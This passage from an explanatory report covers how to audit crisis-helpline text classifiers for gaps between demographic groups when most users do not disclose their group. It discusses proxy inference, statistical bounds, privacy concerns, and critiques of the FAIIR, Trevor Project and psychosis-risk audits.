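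*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) works out both errors in general. In one example, a lender approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one. If the rich neighbourhood is 70% white and the poor one 30%, the true gap in approval rates is 40 percentage points, but thresholding gives 100. In a second example, the lender slightly favours Black applicants within each neighbourhood. The true gap is then 10 points, but thresholding gives 46.

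They then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications in which applicants had stated their race. The proxy was the racial make-up of the applicant's census tract. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and weighting understated them. Thresholding overstated the gaps mainly because the Black and Hispanic applicants it counted came mostly from tracts where their own group dominated, and these applicants had lower approval rates than Black and Hispanic applicants elsewhere. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 made the overstatement worse and increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%. The lower cut-off did better here only because two opposite errors partly cancelled out, so a low cut-off is not safer in general.

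### Why the true gap can usually only be bounded

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that the problem in the table is general. They consider an auditor with two data sets that can't be joined, one with proxies and outcomes and the other with proxies and group membership. Unless the proxy perfectly predicts either the group or the outcomes, the data are compatible with more than one gap in flag rates, recall or precision. Statisticians say that such a gap is not identified, meaning that even an infinite amount of data would leave a range of possible values.

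The auditor can calculate that range. In each region, the number of misses that belong to H is at most H's positives or the region's misses, whichever is smaller. It is at least H's positives plus the region's misses minus all the region's positives, or zero if that is negative. In the east, H has 300 positives and there are 160 misses, so between 0 and 160 of the misses belong to H. Adding up the extremes over both regions gives the last two rows of the table, and the true gap is between −0.40 and 0.40. Unlike the worst-case bounds for non-response, these bounds use the proxy's information about who the users are.

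Kallus and colleagues applied the method to 14,903 mortgage applications, with county, income or both as proxies for race. Every range contained the true gap but was wide and included zero. Sampling error added very little to the width, so a larger sample would hardly have helped. In a second study, of an algorithm for dosing the blood thinner warfarin, genetic data predicted race much better and the ranges were narrow, but a helpline has no comparable data.

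These bounds, like those for non-response, are least useful for rare groups. If the classifier misses 20% of the positives and no user has more than a 5% probability of belonging to a group, the group's recall could be anything from 0 to 1.

Unlike the lender, a helpline knows the group, the text and the classifier's output for each discloser. It can therefore hide some disclosers' answers, compute the gap from proxies alone and compare it with the gap from the real answers. If the real gap is 0.12 and the gap from proxies is 0.04, the proxy is unfit for this purpose, however accurate it is for individuals. If the two gaps agree, the proxy works for disclosers, but this doesn't show that it works for people who left the form blank.

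### Can three weak proxies do the job?

Zhu and colleagues agree that using proxies directly is misleading, and show a case in which the gap measured with proxies was 0.02 but the true gap was above 0.10. But they argue that an auditor with three poor proxies can work out how often each is wrong and correct for it.

Suppose three proxies each guess whether a user belongs to a group. Their guesses can form eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the group's true share and, for each proxy, the rate at which it misses members and the rate at which it wrongly includes others. The auditor can solve for all seven and then correct the measured gap if each proxy is better than random guessing and the proxies' errors are independent among users who truly belong to the same group. The formal result also requires the three proxies to have the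 same error rates.

They tested this on COMPAS, the tool that predicts reoffending, and on six models trained on the same data. The proxies were three programs that guess race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. For the gap in recall, the average error was as follows, as a share of the true gap:

| Method | Error across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Proxies used directly | 49% to 60% |
| Weighting by probability | 62% to 71% |
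| Correction with one set of error rates for everyone | 6% to 29% |
| Correction with separate error rates for each prediction | 24% to 64% |

The first correction is a large improvement. The second is the one the theory supports when a proxy's errors depend on the classifier's prediction, but it did worse than no correction for three of the seven models. According to the paper, this may be because the conditions fail within the smaller subsets of data.

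A text service will struggle to meet the independence condition. Three models that read the same conversation will usually fail on the same people, such as a transgender teenager who writes only about exams. If all three always agree, the method estimates that none of them makes mistakes and corrects nothing. Proxies based separately on a name, a phone region and a text would be better, but a name and a region reveal almost nothing about sexual orientation. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a chi-squared test to check whether the proxies' guesses are independent. This test would mislead if run on all users together, because proxies that track the same attribute tend to agree. The service would have to run it separately within each group of users who disclosed their demographics, and a group of 100 conversations is too small to show much.

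The other condition is easy to meet but guarantees little for a rare group. If a group makes up 1% of positives, a proxy that finds 30% of its members and wrongly includes 1% of everyone else is far better than guessing, but only 23% of the people it selects are members. Wrong guesses shrink the measured gap, as wrong answers on the form do, so a true gap of 0.20 appears as about 0.045 if the errors are unrelated to recall.

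### When the proxy and the classifier read the same words

In theory, a proxy that reads the whole text could solve the identification problem, but only if its probability were exactly right for every conversation, including those of non-disclosers. Chen and colleagues point out that weighting gives the right answer if the proxy uses all the inputs that determine the outcome. A classifier's flag depends only on the text, and if the reference label does too, such a proxy meets this condition for recall. No model trained on a few hundred disclosers comes close to the required accuracy, and since every conversation is different, nobody could check whether a model had reached it.

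Inferring a user's group from the same text the classifier reads can bias the recall estimate, because the words that reveal the group may also make the conversation easier or harder to classify. Suppose 100 positive conversations come from transgender users, and the user mentions being transgender in 40 of them. The users write openly in those 40, and the classifier catches 36 of them. It also catches 36 of the other 60. True recall is 0.72, but a proxy that finds only the 40 gives an estimate of 0.90. If recall for everyone else is 0.80, the auditor will report that the classifier works better for transgender users when it works worse.

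The proxy can also underestimate recall. If the classifier does worse on text with identity words and catches 24 of the 40 but 51 of the 60, true recall is 0.75 and the proxy gives 0.60. Building the classifier on a large language model may strengthen this link between wording and errors, since the classifier may respond to the same cues as the proxy. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that signs of race, gender and age in users' wording changed the models' answers on medicine, law and salaries.

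A proxy's mistakes can also follow stereotypes. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their demographics and asked a language model to infer those demographics from the remaining messages. The model recognised 89% of the men but only 50% of the women, and none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A review of 600 of its explanations showed that it treated technical topics as a sign of a man and contemporary interests as a sign of youth. Such a proxy therefore disproportionately identifies women who write about topics it associates with women. An audit that relies on it could miss a classifier's poor performance on women who write about programming.

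### The depression study

Aguirre and colleagues studied depression classifiers on Twitter data that lacked reliable demographics. They inferred race with a model based on single words, which was 82.3% accurate, and gender with a similar model, which was 83.3% accurate. Both models used the same tweets from which the classifiers then predicted depression.

They made three attempts to limit the damage:

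- They kept only users whose likeliest group had a probability above 0.95.
- They split each user's tweets at random into two halves, inferring demographics from one half and depression from the other.
- For 622 users in the smaller data set, they obtained names and inferred gender and ethnicity from those.

The classifiers generally scored lower for people of colour under all three methods, so it is less likely that one faulty proxy produced the whole pattern, but each check has a weakness. Splitting the tweets keeps the two models from using the same sentence, but both still use text in the same person's style. The high-confidence filter keeps people whose language is most typical of their inferred group, which may be why it produced the largest gaps. The main results use this filter because it needed the least computing. Names are the most independent source, but using them also changed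 the apparent make-up of the data. White users and women were over-represented when demographics were inferred from text, while Black users and men were over-represented when they were inferred from names. Some of that difference may come from which users the researchers had names for.

The bootstrap intervals don't include any of this uncertainty, because each user kept the same inferred group in every resample. An auditor can include some of it by drawing a new group for each user from the proxy's probabilities in every resample. This would widen the intervals, but it would not correct errors linked to the text.

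The study also offers a possible cause of the gap. The classifiers used counts of words such as "I" and "we", which earlier research had found that people with depression use more often. In the smaller data set, this pattern did not appear among people of colour. But that finding depends on the same inferred groups, and women of colour had the lowest F1 in one data set and the highest in the other. The study therefore gives good reason to suspect that these classifiers work unequally, but much weaker evidence about which groups they work worse for.

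### The Shout study

Liu and colleagues used a proxy model to infer the demographics of people who texted Shout, the British text line. They started from 271,445 conversations held between February 2018 and April 2020 and removed the shortest and longest third or so. The longest conversations typically involve very high risk. They adapted a language model to the service's conversations, then trained it on the survey answers to predict whether each texter was aged 13 or under, had an autism diagnosis, or belonged to a "non-binary" category that also included transgender men and women.

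The model predicted a smaller share for each group than the survey had found. The researchers conclude that texters in these groups are more likely than others to complete the survey. They write that autistic and non-binary texters are over-represented fivefold, but their figures give a factor of about five for autism and only three for gender.

The model may instead be missing many members of these groups. For autism, it relies on words that name the diagnosis, and it relies on similarly direct words for the other two groups. The influential words for gender included "trans" and "transgender". Those for age included numbers up to 13, which often appear because a volunteer who suspects that the texter is a child asks their age. Non-respondents may well say less about themselves, which would make them easier to miss.

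Assigning each texter to the most likely group makes such an undercount worse. If 100 texters each have a 6% probability of being autistic, about six of them are autistic, but the model predicts none. Adding up the probabilities would avoid this error.

Which explanation is right depends largely on the reported accuracy, which was about 96% for all three groups. The researchers call it "weighted accuracy" and define it as accuracy averaged for each class. If that means the average of the shares of members and non-members classified correctly, the model misses few members. If it is ordinary accuracy, the figures are unimpressive, since a model that never predicted autism would be right for 93.8% of respondents. The difference matters enormously for the true shares:

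| Group | Survey share | Predicted share | Highest true share if the accuracy is averaged over the two classes | True share if it is ordinary accuracy and there are no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13 or under | 6.63% | 4.35% | 4.8% | 12.1% |
| Autism diagnosis | 6.18% | 1.28% | 1.4% | 5.2% |
| Non-binary or transgender | 4.94% | 1.60% | 1.7% | 9.2% |

All three groups are over-represented in the survey on the first reading, but two of them could be under-represented on the second. The stated definition favours the first reading, and reporting how many of the autistic respondents in the held-out data the model found would show which is correct. Both columns also assume that the model works as well on non-respondents as on respondents. Nobody has tested this, but asking a random sample of non-respondents for their demographics would show whether it is true.

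The proxy would be unsuitable for measuring recall even if the estimate of a group's size were correct. The texters it finds are mainly those who name their identity, and a suicide-risk classifier may perform differently on them than on the rest of the group.

### Whether to infer orientation and gender identity at all

Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, describe sexual orientation and gender identity as typical examples of attributes that an auditor can't observe, because nobody asked or because people have good reason not to answer. They also argue that some attributes are "fundamentally unmeasurable", because identities can change over time and between social settings. A model may then have no fixed true answer to predict.

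Their main practical objection is the risk of outing, which means revealing someone's orientation or gender identity without their consent. People who are outed can lose their home, their job or, in some countries, their freedom or their life. Hospitals have tried to identify LGBTQ patients from clinical notes in order to check the quality of their care. Tomasev and colleagues point out that such a model may also identify patients who never told their doctor. A crisis line that stored a guess beside each transcript would create the same danger, and a wrong guess could also harm a straight teenager if a parent saw it.

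Opponents of inferring sexual orientation also object that the models rely on stereotypes and can encourage the belief that appearance or behaviour defines a gay person. They cite a 2017 attempt to predict orientation from 35,326 photographs of faces, which reported high accuracy but which later critics found badly flawed. Stereotyping also creates a statistical problem in an audit, because the proxy group would leave out everyone who doesn't fit the stereotype.

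Inferring demographics also raises a consent problem for a helpline. If someone chose "prefer not to answer", inferring the answer overrides that choice. A question left blank is more ambiguous, but users who were told the questions were optional could reasonably feel deceived if the helpline inferred their answers.

In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data which indirectly reveal a person's sexual orientation are special-category data. A European service should therefore assume that an inferred orientation needs the same legal basis as a disclosed one. Zaman and Garimella repeat a common criticism that data protection law covers the data people provide much better than the conclusions drawn from them, but the ruling makes this less true for sensitive attributes.

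The case for measuring anyway is that undetected harm continues. Tomasev and colleagues cite a survey in which 40% of LGBTQ respondents had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, so a classifier that misses them could lead to deaths. They also describe a model for predicting HIV infections that identified 46.4% of the men who later became infected but none of the women. The developers knew this only because they had recorded sex. Aguirre and colleagues similarly argue that companies already use such software and that an imperfect study is better than none.

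That argument is strongest when the proxy can detect the harm. A proxy for race or gender can give a useful early warning if names are available and it has worked in a test on users who disclosed. For orientation and gender identity at a text line, the proxy's errors are likely to be large, linked to the classifier's own errors, and impossible to check on the people who matter most. The risk to users is also highest for these traits, so a service would do better to ask more people about them than to guess.

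### Compromises that protect privacy

A service that uses proxies can avoid keeping guesses about individual users. A program can compute each user's probabilities, add them to the group totals for caught and missed positives, and delete them immediately. Counsellors and labellers never see the guesses, although the program still processes sensitive data.

Zhu and colleagues propose deliberately weak proxies. The program flips each guess with a probability of 0.4, so a recorded guess is at most 1.5 times as likely for a member of the group as for anyone else. This protects users from someone who sees only the recorded guess, but anyone who has the stored transcripts can run a better model on them. The noise also makes the method useless for small groups. If 1% of users belong to a group and the guesses were perfect before the flipping, only 1.5% of the users recorded as members would be members.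 A true gap of 0.20 would be measured as less than 0.002.

Developers can also group conversations by how people write. Wang and colleagues note that dialect may be the most relevant attribute when auditing a toxicity classifier. A helpline could compare recall for messages in fluent and less fluent English, or for direct and indirect statements of danger, and include every conversation whether or not the user filled in the form. This would show developers which kinds of text the classifier needs to handle better, but not how well it serves refugees or gay teenagers.

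Developers can also try to improve a classifier without knowing anyone's demographic group. Some methods train it to do better on the cases it handles worst, though Wang and colleagues warn that these may be outliers unconnected to a disadvantaged group. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) describes a way to make a model rely less on identity signals in users' profile texts, and explicitly rejects using the method to infer who those users are. To check whether such a change has closed a gap between demographic groups, the service still needs users who have disclosed their group.

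## Published audits and what their numbers support

The audit at Kids Help Phone, the Canadian service for young people, is the best one to re-examine because it covers a real text line and reports the number of conversations in every group, so readers can check what the scores support. An American crisis service and two clinical studies dealt with small groups in other ways.

### The Kids Help Phone classifier

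Obadinma and colleagues built a classifier called FAIIR to save crisis responders some work by suggesting issue tags for text conversations. When a conversation ends, the responder picks at least one of 19 tags, such as "Suicide", "Grief" or "Abuse, Physical". The researchers had 703,975 conversations from between January 2018 and February 2023, and kept 140,795 for testing. The figures below come from the February 2025 version of their preprint. The study also appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*.

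FAIIR assigns every tag it scores above 0.25, a low threshold that favours recall over precision. The published precision, recall and F1 are per-conversation averages. For example, if the responder chose only "Suicide" and FAIIR suggests "Suicide", "Depressed" and "Isolated", that conversation has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.33 and an F1 of 0.50. Over the test set, recall was 0.81, precision 0.58 and F1 0.64.

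The researchers then computed the scores for 27 subgroups by gender, orientation, identity and ethnicity, plus a row for users who preferred not to answer the identity question. They concluded that FAIIR performs consistently across demographic groups. The Vector Institute, which helped to build FAIIR, repeats this conclusion in its summary *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025), but omits the group sizes and adds that the consistency "ensures equitable support".

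### How many conversations the audit covers

The preprint describes the subgroups as representing 17% of service users, but the gender rows total only 7,932 conversations, or 5.6% of the test set. The orientation rows total 7,360 conversations and the ethnicity rows 3,066 (2.2%). This may be partly because users had about two conversations each. If each of the 59,603 survey respondents answered after only one conversation, about 8.5% of conversations would have a survey answer, or about 11,900 in the test set. Some of those respondents will also have skipped the gender question.

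Thirteen of the 27 subgroups have fewer than 100 conversations. The survey offers ten identity groups, including newcomers and blind people, but the table has no row for either.

Calculating an interval around a group's F1 requires the standard deviation of F1 across conversations. The preprint doesn't report this, but its other figures put bounds on it. F1 averaged 0.64 overall. FAIIR chose exactly the right tags in 25% of test conversations, so F1 was 1 in those and must have averaged about 0.52 in the rest. The standard deviation is therefore at least 0.21, which it would be if every other conversation scored exactly 0.52. It can't be higher than 0.48, the maximum for any score between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.64.

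The intervals in this table are based on an assumed standard deviation of 0.30 in every group. The last column shows how many conversations about physical abuse each group would have if the topic were as common there as in the whole test set, where responders used the physical abuse tag 1,673 times.

| Group | Conversations | F1 | 95% interval | Expected conversations about physical abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
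| Female | 5,955 | 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.66 | 71 |
| Non-binary | 501 | 0.63 | 0.60 to 0.66 | 6 |
| Trans male | 173 | 0.64 | 0.60 to 0.68 | 2 |
| Agender | 35 | 0.65 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.4 |
| Trans female | 32 | 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.4 |
| European ancestry | 2,376 | 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.66 | 28 |
| African or Caribbean | 134 | 0.61 | 0.56 to 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Refugee | 96 | 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.69 | 1.1 |
| Deaf | 17 | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.80 | 0.2 |
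| First Nations | 10 | 0.66 | 0.47 to 0.85 | 0.1 |

The gap between female and trans female users is 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.16. Even with the smallest possible standard deviation, 0.21, the interval would include zero. So these 32 conversations don't show that FAIIR works less well for trans female users, but they don't rule out a serious gap either.

First Nations users have the lowest recall in the table, at 0.73, but they account for only ten conversations, so one conversation can change the figure by 0.10. The ethnicity question has a separate row for Indigenous users, whose recall is 0.88 across 74 conversations, which makes a large problem less likely. The data don't link repeat conversations from the same user, so the correct intervals are all at least as wide as those given.

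The last column matters more for safety. The preprint gives no scores for individual tags within subgroups, and scores for a rare tag would be meaningless in most subgroups. The trans female row probably contains no conversations about physical abuse, in which case the audit's results would be the same even if FAIIR missed every such conversation from trans female users.

### Why a small standard deviation is not enough

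The paper's main evidence for equal performance is the standard deviation of the F1 scores within each category, which is 0.023 for gender, 0.010 for orientation, 0.018 for identity and 0.024 for ethnicity. This calculation gives the 32 conversations from trans female users the same weight as the 5,955 from female users. The trans female row accounts for about three quarters of the variance between the gender rows, and without it the standard deviation would be 0.008. For ethnicity, the "Unspecified" row, which isn't an ethnic group, accounts for more than half of the variance.

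If FAIIR worked equally well for everyone and F1 varied between conversations by 0.30, the six gender scores would typically have a standard deviation of about 0.032, and the eight identity scores about 0.055. The published figures are lower than both, so they provide no evidence of a gap. But real differences of 0.05 would be hard to detect among the identity scores, where chance alone can produce a spread of 0.055.

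### The t-test

The researchers also ran a one-sample t-test and reported a p-value below 0.001, which they interpreted as showing no significant difference between the subgroups' F1 scores and the overall score. A one-sample t-test assumes that a set of numbers has a stated average, and a small p-value is evidence against that assumption. If the stated average was the overall F1, a p-value below 0.001 would suggest that the subgroup scores differ from it, the opposite of what the researchers concluded.

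The published scores suggest a mistake in the test or in its description. The 27 F1 scores have an average of 0.644 and a standard deviation of 0.020. Testing them against 0.64 gives a t-value of 1.1 and a p-value of about 0.27. Rounding in the published scores could change the p-value somewhat, but could not bring it below 0.001. Accidentally testing the scores against zero would give a tiny p-value, which would show only that FAIIR's F1 is not zero.

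Even a correct p-value of 0.27 would not establish equal performance. A non-significant result can come from a lack of data. The test also covers only the average of the 27 scores, so an F1 of 0.54 for one group and 0.74 for another would cancel out. Finally, it treats the rows as independent, but they overlap because the same user can appear under gender, orientation, identity and ethnicity.

### What the audit does support

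The researchers' conclusion is fairly well supported for the large groups. With an equivalence margin of 0.05 in F1 and the same assumed standard deviation, the 90% interval for the gap between male and female users runs from about −0.01 to 0.03, well inside the margin. The intervals comparing gay or lesbian, bisexual and unsure users with heterosexual users also stay inside the margin, even after allowing 0.01 for rounding. The interval for non-binary users ends at 0.043, but rounding could push it just over the margin.

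With a very large comparison group, an auditor needs roughly 300 conversations from a subgroup to have a good chance of showing that its F1 is equivalent within 0.05. Nine of the 27 subgroups have that many. For the other 18, "we could not tell" would have been a more accurate finding than "no difference". These findings apply only to users who answered the survey, and to F1 averaged over all tags.

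The researchers did several things well. They relied on users' own answers instead of guessing their demographics, reported precision and recall separately, and kept trans, agender and deaf users in their own rows instead of merging them into "other". Most importantly, they printed the counts, which all of these calculations require.

The FAIIR paper reports no subgroup scores for the 84,832 conversations on which the model ran silently from February to September 2023, before it went into service. If users disclosed their demographics at the same rate, adding these conversations would raise the number from trans female users from 32 to about 51. Training the model five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the original data and scoring it on that fifth, would give about 160 conversations from trans female users and cut the margin of error on their F1 from 0.10 to 0.05. This would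 take five times as much computing and would test the training method rather than one finished model.

### Lower precision for African or Caribbean users

Precision is 0.51 for African or Caribbean users and 0.57 for users of European ancestry. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval for the gap runs from about 0.01 to 0.11. If the standard deviation were above 0.35, which is possible, the interval would include zero. The gap would also not be significant after correcting for the seven comparisons with European ancestry. It is therefore not an established finding, but it would be a good choice if the service had time to follow up only one gap.

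The other scores in the two rows suggest that precision is lower for African or Caribbean users mainly because their conversations have fewer reference tags to match. Recall is 0.85 and accuracy is 0.90 in both rows, so FAIIR gets about 1.9 of the 19 tags wrong per conversation in either group. The precision, recall and accuracy scores are consistent with responders giving about 2.0 tags to each conversation with an African or Caribbean user and 2.4 to each one with a user of European ancestry, while FAIIR added about 1.6 wrong tags in both. This calculation is rough because it treats averages over conversations as if they were totals.

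African or Caribbean users may raise fewer issues per conversation, or responders may fail to tag some of the issues these users raise. In the second case, the audit would count FAIIR's correct suggestions of those issues as errors. A second team could settle this by retagging the 134 conversations without seeing the first tags.

### How good the original tags are

Each conversation's reference tags come from the one responder who handled it, and normally nobody reviews them. To check the tags, 12 trained responders reviewed 40 conversations. Three reviewers of each conversation saw FAIIR's suggestions, and another three worked without them. The comparison with the reviewers who worked blind came out as follows, averaged over five definitions of agreement:

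| Compared with the reviewers | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tags | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| FAIIR's tags | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

FAIIR's tags matched the reviewers' judgments better than the original tags did. That is encouraging for the tool, but it makes the audit less reliable, because the audit counts a disagreement with the original tags as FAIIR's error. However, the 40 conversations were harder to tag than usual. The researchers picked half at random from those with four or more tags, and chose some of the others because they were ambiguous or seemed mislabelled. The original tags are probably more accurate for ordinary conversations.

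The Vector Institute's summary also wrongly attributes the 90.9% agreement with crisis responders to the silent test. In the preprint, that figure comes from this review of 40 conversations.

Forty conversations are far too few to show whether the tags are less accurate for some demographic groups, and the preprint doesn't give the reviewed users' demographics. The largest question the audit leaves open is whether FAIIR, which was trained on the same responders' tags, misses whatever they tend to miss, which might include emotional abuse described by boys.

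FAIIR's input could also contribute to performance gaps between groups. It begins with a sentence stating the conversation's priority, which a separate algorithm sets from the user's first words. Any of 56 English or 73 French words raises the user's priority. For the tag "Suicide", recall was 0.93 in high-priority conversations and 0.84 in medium-priority ones. Some of this difference is expected because users who name their danger at once are easier to classify. But if members of a group describe danger in words that aren't on the list, they could wait longer and also be tagged less reliably. The service could check this by comparing how often each group's conversations about suicide receive high priority. It could also compare English with French conversations, which the audit does not do.

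### Why recall is higher among users who answered

Recall is 0.86 for female users and 0.81 for the whole test set. Chance can't explain this difference, because with 5,955 conversations the margin of error on the 0.86 is at most 0.01, however much recall varies between conversations. A difference in averaging doesn't seem to explain it either, because both reported F1 scores are about 0.04 lower than the F1 calculated from average precision and average recall, as happens when F1 is averaged over conversations.

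So users who filled in the survey probably differ from the rest in ways that affect FAIIR. Conversations tagged "Did Not Engage", in which the user never replied to the greeting and so probably skipped the survey too, explain little of the difference. Recall for that tag is also 0.81, so leaving those conversations out would hardly change the average. Users who answer the survey may write more openly or stay longer, but the published figures aren't enough to tell which.

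The accuracy figures, 0.90 in most subgroups and 0.94 overall, seem to show the opposite, but they are less reliable evidence because the preprint gives no threshold for the 0.94. An early version of the model had an accuracy of 0.938, with a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.53. The finished model is closer to that precision and recall at a threshold of 0.5 (0.65 and 0.64) than at the audit's threshold of 0.25 (0.58 and 0.81), so the 0.90 and the 0.94 may come from different thresholds. The recall figures are both for 0.25, which makes them better evidence that disclosers differ.

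### The Trevor Project's comparison with its old system

The Trevor Project, the American crisis service for LGBTQ young people, uses a classifier to assign users to a standard or priority queue for a counsellor. The classifier takes as input the answers to four intake questions, including a free-text account of what is going on (Lee, Fichter and colleagues, 2020, *How The Trevor Project assesses LGBTQ youth suicide risk with TensorFlow*). The reference label comes from the counsellor's risk assessment after talking with the user.

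The team computed the false positive rate and the false negative rate (1 minus recall) of each finished version of the model for more than 20 demographic categories, including combinations. These are the right measures for a queue because a false negative leaves a young person at high risk waiting longer, and a false positive puts someone ahead of others who may need help more. An average F1 over many tags is much less informative about either harm.

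The team required that the model not favour or disfavour any group more often than the previous system did. This makes sense for a service choosing between two systems, but it allows old gaps to continue. Suppose the previous system missed 30% of high-risk users in one group and 15% in another, and the new one misses 20% and 5%. Both groups are better off and the gap is still 15 percentage points, but high-risk users in the first group are four times as likely to be missed as those in the second.

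Lee and colleagues publish no group sizes, error rates or intervals, so outsiders can't check whether the model met the standard. Twenty categories with two error rates each make 40 comparisons. If the old and new systems were equally good, the new one would look worse in about half of them by chance. The team must have found large improvements almost everywhere or accepted some deterioration, but they don't explain which. They do report that the model performed better and was less biased than a simpler one based only on the multiple-choice questions.

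The labels limit accuracy here too, because young people could give very similar answers at intake and then receive opposite risk ratings from counsellors. No classifier can get all of these cases right, and if they are more common in one group, that group will have higher error rates.

According to VentureBeat, users of the chat service can choose to state their sexual orientation, gender identity and ethnicity on the intake form. Users of the text-message service aren't asked for this information, so an audit based on the form can't cover them.

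### Intervals in the psychosis-risk study

Zhu, Tashevski and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, published what the other two audits lack: an interval for every gap. They tested 11 language models on transcripts of interviews with 373 people, most of whom were at high risk of psychosis. They divided the transcripts into 4,691 segments, each about one type of symptom, and compared the models' ratings with those of trained researchers. These gaps are for the most accurate model, Llama-3.3-70B, with 95% bootstrap intervals:

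| Comparison | Gap in recall | Gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 18, compared with over 18 | 0.16 (0.10 to 0.23) | 0.04 (0.02 to 0.07) |
| Female, compared with male | 0.02 (−0.06 to 0.10) | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.01) |
| Non-binary, compared with male | 0.10 (−0.02 to 0.21) | 0.06 (−0.005 to 0.13) |

The study calls the age disparities small. A recall gap of 0.16 is not small by most standards. It apparently favours the under-18s, which means that out of every hundred symptoms that researchers rated as significant, the model missed 16 more in adults. With a margin of 0.05, the whole interval lies beyond what an auditor would accept. (The study also gives the age gap in the share of segments that the model rated positive as 0.010, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.12. The first figure is probably a misprint for 0.10.)

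The study also describes the ethnicity gaps as small, but the intervals for recall are too wide to support that. The recall gap from white participants is 0.08 (interval −0.15 to 0.25) for American Indian or Alaska Native participants and 0.01 (interval −0.09 to 0.11) for Asian participants. Both results are inconclusive on an equivalence test with a margin of 0.05, as is the result for women.

The evidence on false positives is much stronger, because most segments are negatives. The interval for women is well within 0.05 on either side of zero, as is the interval for Black or African American participants (−0.02 to 0.04). This matters because the researchers found that the models had treated ordinary experiences as symptoms, including some that are normal in a person's culture, in about half of the 15 segments where the models were furthest from the human ratings.

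The intervals may be too narrow. Each participant supplied an average of 12 or 13 segments, and Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they resampled people or segments. If they resampled segments and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the intervals should be up to about 1.5 times as wide. The interval for the age gap would then run from about 0.06 to 0.26, which still excludes zero. Only about 16 participants were non-binary, too few for a reliable bootstrap.

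The largest gaps were between the research sites. Recall at Melbourne, the largest site, differed by more than 0.10 from recall at about 11 of the other 18. Recall was 0.38 lower at Hartford than at Melbourne (interval from 0.11 to 0.66 lower) and 0.29 lower at Penn (0.09 to 0.48 lower). With 18 comparisons, neither difference is quite statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. Every comparison also uses Melbourne as the reference, so if its measured recall was high by chance, all the other sites look worse than they are.

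The model's recall may differ between sites because the human ratings do, since different people conducted and rated the interviews at each site. The researchers acknowledge that ratings can also distort comparisons between demographic groups, because a model will look fair if the ratings are biased in the same way it is. A helpline with several call centres could compare recall between them without any demographic answers.

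### A study that left out its smallest groups

For *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* (2024), Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues recorded video interviews with 73 adults, 51 of whom had a mental health condition, and trained classifiers to recognise a condition from faces, voices, words and heart rates. They left out any demographic group with fewer than five members, which removed two Hispanic participants and four of another race from the race comparisons, and two non-binary participants from the gender comparisons.

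Leaving these groups out was reasonable, since two people are too few to estimate an error rate. The researchers also state the rule and the counts, so readers know whom the results leave out. But error rates for groups just above the cut-off are almost as hard to estimate. The false positive rates for all the groups come from only 22 participants, those who had no mental health condition.

Yet the study reports many differences between groups with p-values below 0.001. For example, F1 across the classifiers was higher for white participants than for Asian and Black participants, and higher for men than for women. These p-values come from 100 repeats of cross-validation, each splitting the same 73 people differently. If the classifier misclassifies one Black participant in every repeat, that person counts as 100 errors. More repeats would make the p-values smaller without adding any participants.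 The p-values show that the differences are stable for these 73 people, but they provide almost no evidence about anyone else.

The study's main fairness score is also fragile. For each demographic attribute, it takes the lowest recall in any group divided by the highest, does the same for false positive rates, and keeps the smaller of the two ratios. A score of 1 means that the groups are equal. Suppose that two groups have five healthy participants each, and the classifier raises one false alarm in the first and none in the second. The false positive rates are 0.20 and 0, and the score is 0.005, close to the worst possible, because of one person. (It isn't exactly zero only because the formula adds 0.001 to both rates.)

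Jiang and colleagues then gave each group its own decision threshold. This improved the fairness scores but lowered F1 by 0.06 on average. With so few people, the new thresholds may partly fit noise in the sample. A more basic problem for a crisis line is that it would need to know a user's group to choose the threshold, and most users don't disclose theirs.

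## Reporting the results and deciding what to do

Suppose the example service handles a million conversations a year. Its staff have labelled all 100,000 that came from disclosers last year, and a random 90,000 from users who left the question blank. Before looking at any scores, the auditor chose recall as the metric for the verdicts, group A as the comparison group and 0.05 as the equivalence margin. The table for five of the groups could look like this:

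*Disclosure rate: 10% of conversations and 10% of positives.*

| Group | Conversations | Positives | Flagged | Recall (95% interval) | Precision (95% interval) | Recall gap from A (90% interval) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75,000 | 7,500 | 9,375 | 0.80 (0.79 to 0.81) | 0.64 (0.63 to 0.65) | | Comparison group |
| B | 5,000 | 500 | 620 | 0.79 (0.75 to 0.82) | 0.64 (0.60 to 0.67) | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | Equivalence shown |
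| C | 1,000 | 100 | 119 | 0.74 (0.65 to 0.82) | 0.62 (0.53 to 0.70) | 0.06 (−0.01 to 0.14) | Undetermined |
| D | 2,500 | 250 | 283 | 0.68 (0.62 to 0.73) | 0.60 (0.54 to 0.66) | 0.12 (0.07 to 0.17) | Gap shown |
| K | 40 | 4 | 5 | 0.75 (0.30 to 0.95) | 0.60 (0.23 to 0.88) | 0.05 (−0.14 to 0.44) | Undetermined |
| No answer | 90,000 | 9,000 | 11,160 | 0.79 (0.78 to 0.80) | 0.64 (0.63 to 0.65) | | Not tested |

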